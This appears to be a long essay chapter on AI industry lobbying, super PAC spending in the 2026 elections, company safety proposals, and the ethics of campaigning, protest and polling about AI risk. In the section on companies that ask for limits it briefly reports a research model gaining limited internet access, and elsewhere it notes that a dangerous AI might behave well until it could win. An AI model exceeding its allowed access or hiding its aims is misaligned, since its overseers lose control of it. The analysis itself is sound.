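In 2025, 3,570 federal lobbyists in the United States worked on AI, or 26% of the total, up from 1,332, or 11%, in 2022. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted them in *Generative Influence*, written for the consumer group Public Citizen, by searching lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. Because one lobbyist can serve several clients, they also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairings in 2025, or 82%. The US Chamber of Commerce hired the most lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55).

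Tanglis and O'Grady's figures can't establish their claim that this surge has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". They count a lobbyist if AI appears in a single filing, and the clients include Netflix, Walmart and the American Hospital Association. A lobbyist for a hospital group that wanted the government to pay for AI-read scans would count the same as one for a company fighting a safety law. Congress also fails to legislate on many subjects that attract fewer lobbyists.

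British ministers must disclose whom they meet. lgonza and a co-author, who belong to a group that works with ControlAI, used these disclosures to count at least 530 ministerial meetings related to AI between October 2024 and December 2025. ControlAI had about one. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI, held 314 of the meetings, or about five a week. Industry voices there outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its DeepMind division had 37 meetings with the department, while everyone outside industry had 28 combined. lgonza and the co-author declare their interest in the result, but anyone can check the department's records in *Ministerial gifts, hospitality, travel and meetings with external organisations*.

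A ratio of 8.7 to 1 appears typical of British government. According to Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field* (2025), businesses made up 82.6% of those who met ministers and officials in the departments it examined. Civil society, consumer groups, academics and unions together made up 8.2%, a ratio of about ten to one. So AI companies seem to have the access that British businesses normally have. This won't reassure someone who thinks the whole system favours business, but it is not evidence of a special arrangement for AI.

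Companies dominate less when anyone can take part. *Lost in Translation* (2025) reports that individuals sent 36% of the responses to an Australian government consultation on AI, while firms sent 23.7%. But ministers can question the people they meet, and they will probably never read most of the written responses. Companies can also hire people whom ministers already know. In a letter to the government, published by the UK Parliament, a parliamentarian expressed concern that Matt Clifford, the prime minister's former AI adviser, had taken a global lobbying job.

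### What lobbying has changed

Comparing the text of a bill before and after companies object to it is more informative than counting meetings, because a count can't show what anyone gained from the meetings.

In July 2024 Anthropic told California's legislators that it would support SB 1047, the state's bill on catastrophic AI risks, only if they amended it. The next month the bill's author removed a planned state agency for frontier models and the attorney general's power to sue a company for negligent safety practices before a catastrophe had happened. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom still vetoed it, as other companies had urged.

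New York's RAISE Act, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, became law in a weakened form. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul for changes. The version she signed in December set the maximum fines at $1 million for a first violation, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions, and $3 million for later ones.

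The two laws are good evidence that companies weaken rules meant to reduce catastrophic risk, but weaker evidence that lobbying decides whether such rules exist at all. Hochul also wanted New York's law to match one that California had passed in the meantime, and President Trump was threatening states that regulated AI. Companies also lose some of these fights. Much of the industry wanted Congress to block state AI laws in 2025, and the attempt failed.

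Some of the pressure comes from politicians. Early in 2026 the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill that would have made AI companies more transparent. He refused, attacked "tech oligarch" money in his campaign for the state Senate and won, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). The White House may have been serving donors or acting on its own belief that state laws would slow America down. Fiefia would have faced the same pressure in either case, so it makes sense to count political office among the entrenched interests.

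### The industry goes to the polls

Leading the Future, the AI industry's main super PAC network, copied the method of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 punishing hostile candidates and rewarding friendly ones in both parties. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, jointly gave another $25 million. The network supports light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws.

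OpenAI says it neither funds nor directs the network. But one of the network's operatives has called the company a "corporate funder" with "a say", according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

Public First, a rival network that supports stronger safeguards, formed a few months after Leading the Future. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit tied to the network. One of the reasons Anthropic (2026) gave was the danger that powerful systems might act outside their users' control. It gave another $20 million in July. Anthropic says the group may not use either gift to influence a candidate's election. But a group that receives $40 million for public education can spend more of its other donations on elections, which weakens the restriction. By the end of June Public First Action had raised over $80 million,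 according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's staff can also give to candidates through a separate committee, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) explains.

A much smaller super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, drew on technology workers and unions. It launched in June with $5 million (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). Seven OpenAI employees gave it more than $215,000 in total, partly to counter the company president's network (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). In October the group Guardrails Action wrote to candidates, threatening "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*).

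The two big networks fought their most expensive battle in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and wanted AI regulation. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you" (Fortune, 2026).

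After that, the spending slowed. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman had by then withdrawn a $25 million donation after pressure from technology workers.

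Spending in safe seats earns a super PAC some gratitude and an impressive record. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates this with Fairshake, which backed the winner in about 92% of its races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole cycle. The table combines its figures with those from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) for eight of the more prominent contests.

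| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th (Democratic primary) | Leading the Future, $8.1m against Alex Bores; Public First, about $15m for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and a pro-data-centre super PAC, $4.8m for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future, $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First, $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
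| Montana 1st | Leading the Future, $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R); Guardrails Alliance also spent against him | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her in November | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost |
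| Nebraska Senate | Public First, about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Each of the big networks got the result it wanted in two of its five races. The losses had more to do with party than with AI. Republicans lost six of the seven November contests in the table, so a donor who backed the Republican's opponent in each one would have done better than either network. Graham's opponent did use the AI money against her, though, calling her "Data Center Darline". White puts the AI money behind Graham at nearly $4.1 million, less than Sataua does, but on either figure it was the most the industry spent on a competitive race in November.

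The super PACs seem to have understood that AI was a bad subject to raise. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that praised a candidate, Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) notes that the advertisement did not explicitly mention AI. The industry could therefore spend money on an election without drawing attention to its own issue. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

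Election results can't show whether the money influenced policy. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to sponsor a safety bill, and no one would know. But this influence depends on fear, and legislators had less reason to be afraid after November. The industry also isn't a single interest, since its members spent more than $20 million fighting each other over one seat. An observer quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) said the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

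### Companies that ask for limits

At least one AI company has slowed down voluntarily, which is some evidence that profit does not explain everything these companies do. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes how it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Losing eleven days is a real but small setback in a race. OpenAI also had good commercial reasons to avoid another notorious hack, having already been responsible for one that summer.

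On 30 November Altman and Brockman went further and proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's scores and offered to collaborate, but objected that the measure was easy to game and missed much of what makes models capable.

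It is odd that Brockman made this proposal, because he had helped pay for the campaign against Bores, whose law required much less. He may have changed his mind during a frightening autumn, as the withdrawn donation suggests, or he may consistently prefer limits that companies negotiate among themselves to limits that legislators impose. Under Olson's theory, such an agreement looks quite practical, because a handful of companies can watch each other and each has a lot to lose from a disaster. The companies would be restraining themselves out of self-interest, which would be fine for safety provided the agreement held when one of them fell behind.

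Anthropic's record is equally mixed. In its July announcement, Anthropic wrote that governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims and, ultimately, to "slow or block" dangerous models. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill the company had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would not have required the people who evaluated models to have a licence. It would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

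It would be very hard to prove that an unreleased model was about to cause a catastrophe, so the power to block might have had little practical effect. Anthropic may simply have asked for what it thought Congress would pass. But the sequence fits Culpepper's theory well. While the draft was confidential, Anthropic could offer legislators something milder than its public position. After Politico published the draft, public attention changed it without any marches. The company said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

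### Would AI be safer without these interests?

Companies and politicians might drive the danger less than they appear to, if something else would produce the same race without them.

Rivalry between states is the strongest candidate for a cause of danger other than commercial interest. The Soviet Union built thousands of nuclear weapons without shareholders, and a government laboratory competing with China could cut corners as readily as OpenAI. The two causes are hard to separate, though, because companies invoke the rivalry in their lobbying. The only policy in the Gober advertisement that touched on technology was investment in Texas to "defeat China". If Congress banned super PACs and corporate lobbying, some of the pressure to race would go, but many officials would still think the race was necessary.

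Sincere belief is another possible motive. Brockman says he gives money to shape AI policy and advance OpenAI's mission, according to a summary of his WIRED interview on the news site Attack of the Fanboy. Before his recent donations, which include $25 million to a super PAC supporting Trump, his largest had been $5,400 to Hillary Clinton. The increase is consistent with conviction, but also with protecting his company, and the donations alone don't show which motivated him. Motives are easier to judge when people act against their own interests. The OpenAI employees who funded Guardrails Alliance were supporting rules that could cost their employer money, so belief evidently motivates some people in the industry, presumably including some who oppose regulation.

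Demand explains why companies build capable models. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week, and they did so by choice. But customers pay for a model that is useful to them and have no way to pay for one that is less likely to kill strangers. Demand therefore doesn't excuse companies for testing their models too little, any more than demand for petrol excuses a leaking refinery. A law could correct the problem if companies didn't weaken it first.

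The history of OpenAI suggests that changing who owns the companies wouldn't be enough. Its founders set it up as a non-profit in 2015, partly to keep the pursuit of profit from controlling advanced AI. By 2019 they had decided that donations would never pay for the computers they needed, so they created a profit-making arm to attract investors. A publicly owned laboratory would face the same bill for computers and would have to justify it to a finance ministry, most likely by promising to stay ahead of rival laboratories.

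## When is it right to mobilise the public?

Almost none of the people an AI laboratory might kill have agreed to the risk, whoever owns the laboratory. Many campaigners think this is enough to justify mobilising the public, whether or not the campaign succeeds. The underlying principle is that decisions affecting the public should include input from the people affected. *The Right to AI* (2025) traces this principle to the political theorists Robert Dahl and Jürgen Habermas.

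A strict right not to face risks without consent would forbid nearly everything. Drivers in Britain, for example, kill about 400 pedestrians a year, and pedestrians were never asked to accept that risk. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more workable rule, that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Traffic roughly passes this test, since most pedestrians also travel by car or bus, drivers must carry insurance, and an elected parliament sets the speed limits.

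Frontier AI fits the rule less well. Hundreds of millions of people find chatbots useful, but no insurer could compensate anyone for extinction, and governments have mostly let companies decide how much danger to create. The risk may also be far larger. A British person's chance of dying as a pedestrian in a road accident is about 1 in 170,000 a year, whereas a 10% chance of extinction within a decade would be about 1 in 100 a year. Opponents can reply that elected governments have heard the warnings and chosen not to stop the companies, which is also a democratic decision. This argument is weaker because few politicians have had to defend that choice at an election.

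People who would gain from faster progress have a claim too. A woman with motor neurone disease might die during a pause she never agreed to. If everyone exposed to a risk had a veto, she could veto the pause and her healthy neighbour could veto the AI, leaving no permissible option. A pause enforced by law would stop researchers who want to help her, and holding back a rescuer is worse than not attempting a rescue. Her veto therefore can't be dismissed just because a company that builds a lethal AI kills people, while a pause only fails to save them. Since both vetoes can't stand, consent has to mean a fair collective decision. Her illness gives her a strong claim to be heard in that decision, but not a right to risk everyone else's life.

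The argument from consent supports letting the public decide, whichever way they choose. If an informed majority voted to go ahead, campaigners who relied on consent alone would have to accept the result. Until then they have a case for a halt, because voters can lift a ban later but can't reverse extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in".

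It is less clear which public should decide. Americans make up about 4% of the people at risk, so even a vote of Congress would leave out nearly everyone. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* summarises a proposal to link local citizens' assemblies to the UN's dialogue on AI and to the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. Being open about its plans doesn't give a company the authority to decide for the public. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) makes this objection to the constitution Anthropic wrote and published for its AI, Claude. When Anthropic had members of the public help draft a constitution as an experiment, their version put more weight on impartiality and accessibility than the company's own did.

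### Deciding when experts disagree

People may deserve a say over AI even if they know too little to judge it and the experts are right. The philosopher Thomas Christiano grounds democracy in equality, and thinks institutions must treat people as equals in ways they can recognise. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies his view to whether a superintelligence could rightly govern us, and points out that making better policy doesn't give anyone a right to rule. By the same reasoning, engineers don't gain that right by knowing more than the public.

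The experts also disagree widely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, including more than 95% from Eliezer Yudkowsky and 50% from Geoffrey Hinton. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton, has put it below 0.01%. Some of the figures are for different outcomes. Dario Amodei's 10% to 25% is for anything going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, including through how people or governments use AI.

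Not knowing how likely AI is to destroy humanity doesn't justify a low estimate. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive: science stalls, governments ban dangerous research, the AI's goals turn out to be harmless, or people reliably detect and disable hostile systems. Humanity dies only if all four fail. Someone with no idea about any of them might give each a 50% chance of failing, which makes the chance that all four fail 1 in 16, or about 6%. Grossi (2025) argues in *What are the odds?* that such a person should choose a higher figure because of how the four depend on each other. He also distinguishes risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they aren't, and thinks uncertainty affects any estimate of this kind.

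Holly Elmore's view that the burden of proof belongs with developers also appears in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026). Such a precautionary rule works best for a single dangerous launch. Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), points to dangers that accumulate, where no one development raises the risk by much. A company could pass every test and still end up causing a disaster. Precaution can also count against a pause, if a long one would cause many deaths. Campaigners may therefore raise the alarm while experts disagree, but they must tell people about the disagreement.

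### What the sums say

Consent doesn't settle whether a particular campaign is worth its costs, so some campaigners turn to expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Suppose a campaign costs $50 million, which would save 10,000 lives if spent on malaria nets at roughly $5,000 per life. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people unless governments halt its development, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the campaign brings about a halt that works. The campaign would then save an average of 0.05 × 0.001 × 8 billion = 400,000 lives.

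There is also a 95% chance that the danger was never real, which would make any halt a false alarm. If that halt delayed treatments that would have saved 20 million people, the average loss is 0.95 × 0.001 × 20 million = 19,000 lives. After subtracting this and the 10,000 lives the money could have saved, the campaign still saves a net 371,000 lives on average. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

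| Assumption changed | Chance of disaster | Chance pressure works | Lives lost in a false alarm | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 20 million | 371,000 saved |
| Hinton's estimate | 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 20 million | 3,980,000 saved |
| LeCun's upper limit | 0.01% | 1 in 1,000 | 20 million | 29,000 lost |
| Weaker pressure | 5% | 1 in 100,000 | 20 million | 6,000 lost |
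| Costlier false alarm | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 billion | 560,000 lost |

With the other starting figures unchanged, the campaign breaks even when the chance of disaster is about 0.4%. The chance that pressure works affects whether the campaign is worthwhile only when it is so low that the campaign can't recover its budget. Above that level, better organising increases the expected gain from a good campaign or the expected loss from a bad one, because it multiplies the benefit of a justified halt and the loss from a mistaken one equally.

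Critics distrust these calculations partly because the results depend so much on guesses. Two winners of the same award disagree about whether this campaign saves millions of lives or loses thousands. Less visible assumptions can matter just as much. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people, and at some plausible rates the society should accept almost none.

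Calculations like these can also justify serious wrongdoing. Suppose a lie doubled the campaign's chance of success to 2 in 1,000. On the starting figures, it would save another 381,000 lives on average, and hardly any lie does enough harm to outweigh that. An honest person who trusted her own estimates could reason her way to fraud or worse, so campaigners have good reason to decide what they won't do before they start calculating.

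### May campaigners lead with jobs or children?

Extinction moves fewer people to act than other AI harms do. A milder temptation for campaigners who are deeply worried about extinction is therefore to talk to the public about lay-offs or children's chatbots instead.

There are good reasons for this approach. A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking may talk first about keeping up with his grandchildren and leave cancer for later. Job losses and harm to children are real, and campaigners who refused to discuss them would be telling voters that their worries don't count. Someone who starts by asking why a company can't make its chatbot safe for a teenager may go on to ask what else the company can't control. PauseAI's campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" takes this approach fairly openly, since people can tell from "not just" that the campaign is about more than jobs.

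Suppose an illustrator joins a march because a leaflet told her AI was taking artists' work, and the organisers then tell a minister that 1,000 people marched against superintelligence. The leaflet was accurate, but the organisers have used her presence to support a demand she had never considered. Critics call this manipulation, and one test is whether she would feel cheated if she learned what the organisers wanted. Printing the demand on the leaflet would remove most of the problem.

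Campaigners who appeal to artists should also ask whether their demand would help them. A pause on new models would leave today's image generators on sale, so an organiser who tells an artist that a pause will protect her job is misleading her, even if he cares about artists. The same standard applies to lobbying legislators. Anton Leicht's idea of putting tests for advanced AI into child safety laws is honest if legislators know what the tests are for, but much less honest if they think the tests are only about children.

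Campaigners who object that AI companies expose people to danger without their consent have a particular reason to be open about their cause. Recruiting people without telling them what they are supporting would also deny them informed consent.

### Warning shots and lay-offs

An exchange in *Philosophy of AI* takes up a harder case, in which campaigners stand to gain from other people's suffering. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think an accident may finally persuade humanity to ban dangerous AI research. They imagine a system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. Safety technology stops it, so nobody is alarmed and research continues. In 2040 a stronger system gets past the old safeguards and kills everyone. Preventing one accident can therefore make a worse one more likely. They suggest that people worried about AI should work on turning accidents into bans. One of their precedents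 is the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships.

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be needed. They also doubt that the strategy would work, because the accident would have to be bad enough to alarm people but not so bad that it was too late to act, and a dangerous AI might behave perfectly until it was strong enough to win.

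Sterri and Skjelbred propose drawing on anger over job losses instead. If AI replaced workers quickly in many countries, unions could unite behind a ban on more capable systems, which would incidentally protect everyone from extinction. Slow job losses wouldn't unite workers, because they would find other jobs or blame themselves. Workers "need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write, so they suggest that campaigners might, for a while, support faster automation and oppose policies that soften it, such as labour protections and a basic income.

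Sterri and Skjelbred admit that this is "ethically dubious" but think it better than exploiting accidents, because society already lets firms replace workers with machines. Society allows this largely because automation makes almost everyone richer in the long run. That defence doesn't work here, because these campaigners need the workers to suffer. A factory owner who installs a machine would be happy if the workers found better jobs the next day, but the campaigners would be disappointed. They also hope to end the progress whose long-run benefits are supposed to excuse the harm. Sterri and Skjelbred also concede that sudden mass unemployment could make terrorism, authoritarian government and even nuclear war more likely.

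The plan may also depend on secrecy, because workers won't follow people who helped to put them out of work. Some campaigners would have to speed up automation while others organised the workers who lost their jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred leave open whether anyone could do this without being found out. Deceiving these workers seems far more serious than misleading the illustrator about a march.

In reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they never proposed causing or allowing accidents, only making good use of those that happen, and this is the distinction that matters. Campaigners who cited the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face had done nothing to cause it and wronged nobody by mentioning it. A campaigner could also organise laid-off workers without wronging anyone, provided she supported their unemployment pay.

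Their own position is open to some objection, though. They had suggested that people who favour their strategy may have reason to prefer laws that hold companies responsible after an accident to licences that might prevent one. They now say that raising the chance of an accident isn't the same as allowing it, and that "allowing" properly applies to people who are expected to help and know they could have stopped it. A safety researcher who neglected her work in the hope of a useful disaster would come very close to fitting that description.

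Cappelen and his co-authors also doubt that unrest over jobs would produce a lasting ban. They point out that the Luddites failed to stop textile machinery, and the best counterexample they can find is New Jersey, which still bans drivers from pumping their own petrol. Angry workers in America also don't have much influence over policy in China.

### Blocking the door

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* (2026), police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but they refused. A jury convicted one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, 68, on four charges. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail hopes to reconnect with Rafael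 Mandelman* reports that she was sentenced to 14 days and expected to serve seven. Her lawyer told the publication that the judge had dismissed, on free-speech grounds, the charge of interfering with a business.

Despite the headline of Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026), another member of the woman's group, Guido Reichstadter, had already spent time in custody. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* reports that he went to jail for allegedly defying a court order to stay away from OpenAI.

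In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls gave the classic account of when such lawbreaking is justified. He defined civil disobedience as breaking the law publicly, non-violently and conscientiously to change laws or policies, while accepting the legal consequences. He argued that it should oppose a clear and serious injustice, usually after legal appeals have failed. He also argued that groups with equally good causes should not all do it at once, because respect for the law may collapse.

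Kaufmyn acted openly, and Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) quotes her as willing to accept the consequences. Chaining the door is harder to defend than sitting in front of it, since people inside may need to escape a fire. The requirement of a clear injustice is also hard to meet, because Rawls wanted protesters to appeal to a sense of justice they share with the majority. Expert estimates of the danger range from 0.01% to 95%, so the danger is not an obvious wrong, though the lack of any public decision about it is a more obvious one.

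Campaigners also hadn't exhausted legal means by February 2025. They had lost California's SB 1047 to a veto, but PauseAI's protests were still tiny. Rawls did allow that some cases are so extreme that people needn't try legal means first, and Stop AI would say this is one of them.

Candice Delmas thinks the usual standard is too strict. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), she argues that covert, offensive or even violent resistance can sometimes be justified, and that people may have a duty to resist, partly because they have a duty to rescue others from serious danger. Her argument fits Stop AI's worldview. David Krueger, an AI researcher who spoke in Kaufmyn's support before her trial, said the companies "have put a gun to all of our heads".

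If that were literally true, self-defence would permit far more than blocking a doorway. But defensive action must have some chance of preventing the harm. The blockade took place on a Saturday, and OpenAI trains its models in data centres elsewhere, so a locked office door could hardly have slowed the training. The necessity defence that Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to use, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a worse harm, faces the same problem. The blockade is easier to defend as a way to get the protesters' concerns heard.

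In *Democratic Disobedience* (2005), Daniel Markovits argues that protesters may break the law to make a democracy face a question it has neglected, but not to impose their own answer. A short blockade demanding a public vote on superintelligence could meet this standard, but one meant to shut OpenAI until it gave in could not. The students who occupied OpenAI's Washington lobbying office in August 2026 chose a more fitting target, because companies use such offices to influence legislators. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* that police removed 13 of them after two hours.

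A hunger strike endangers only the striker and needn't break any law. On 2 December 2026, Elliot Callender, 22, reached the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, sees a gap between the movement's sense of urgency and its openness to drastic measures. This gap isn't necessarily hypocrisy, since someone can think a catastrophe likely and still doubt that a hunger strike or a chained door would help prevent it.

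## Does public worry about AI turn into action?

Most people who worry about AI never write to a politician. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September 2026, found that 38% of American adults said they were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. Three weeks later, about two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco as part of a national walkout to freeze AI. Campaigners see vast potential support in poll figures like these, but a sceptic could conclude that the worry is too shallow to lead to action.

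### How much support is there for a halt?

Pollsters with no stake in the answer find that most Americans think AI is developing too fast. From 24 to 28 September, the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from a randomly sampled panel. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 54% of Republicans, and 8% too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, add that about eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, while about half said the same about promoting innovation.

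Support for a halt depends much more on the question asked. The Future of Life Institute (2025; *New Poll*, 2026) reports large majorities for a halt, but it also campaigns for one. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, got a similar result when it asked about Bernie Sanders's proposed law, according to Common Dreams. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey by the public relations firm Bryson Gillette. Fox News and Rutgers University attached a reason to each possible answer (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*; Rutgers, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*).

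| Pollster and date | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | US adults | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 likely voters | No superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe | 69% agree, 9% disagree |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | A pause until rules exist, plus a ban on superintelligence | 68% in favour |
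| Bryson Gillette, October 2026 | US voters | Companies building superintelligence | Over half opposed |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | US adults | Four options on the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
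| Rutgers, August 2026 | US adults | Strict regulation because of the risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% strict, 25% minimal |

Quinnipiac's 30% is compatible with the two-thirds majorities, because people may support a pause that isn't their first choice. In a group of 100 people, 30 might most like AI companies to stop and 47 might most like them to slow down. If a pollster asks only about a pause, the 30 will say yes. Perhaps 35 of the 47 will too, because a pause is closer to what they want than carrying on. The pause then has 65% support, although it is the first choice of only 30 of those 65 people. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

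Support also rises when a poll question adds a condition or combines several aims. A pause "until safety is proven" may sound short to someone who expects the proof next year. In its 2026 poll, the Future of Life Institute also asked voters to choose between two visions of AI. One had human control, protection for children, strong privacy rights and accountable companies, and the other had fast progress with few rules. Voters preferred the first by 80% to 10%, but a voter who cared only about protecting children also had to choose it.

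When pollsters offer alternatives, regulation keeps more of its support than a halt does. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. The institute favours regulation, but the independent pollster Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of such standards even if they slowed development. A legislator can safely assume that a safety law would be popular, but not that most of her constituents would rank a halt first.

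### Popular but not a priority

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to raise public concern about AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). In America, health care costs, the deficit and inflation still stood out as big national problems in May 2026 (Shepard, 2026, *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems*).

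Few people mention AI unprompted, even when asked about extinction. When researchers asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, without giving them a list, 58% mentioned climate change and about 9% mentioned AI. Quinnipiac's 73% came from a question that suggested the idea to respondents.

Americans who did want to base their vote on AI in 2026 had trouble choosing a party. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more on the subject, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

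People object more firmly to things they expect to affect them directly. Seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data centre in their area, and 48% strongly oppose one (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, Gallup). Among US workers, 27% worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Gallup). That is far fewer than the 73% who worry about human survival, but these workers can say exactly what they could lose. Local opponents of a data centre can also object at a planning meeting.

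A movement doesn't need most people to care, provided the ones who do are willing to act. Trippenbach and colleagues sorted Seismic's respondents into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions about AI and society, and identified those that were both worried about AI and inclined to take civic action. They call one of these groups "World Guardians" and estimate that it includes 31 million people across the five countries. Its members are older and better off than average, and they vote often and sign petitions. Across the whole survey, however, women and people on lower incomes worried most. This may explain part of the gap between worry and action, since poorer people tend to vote less. The estimate of 31 million is generous because it relies on people's own accounts of how active they are.

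### Jobs and children against extinction

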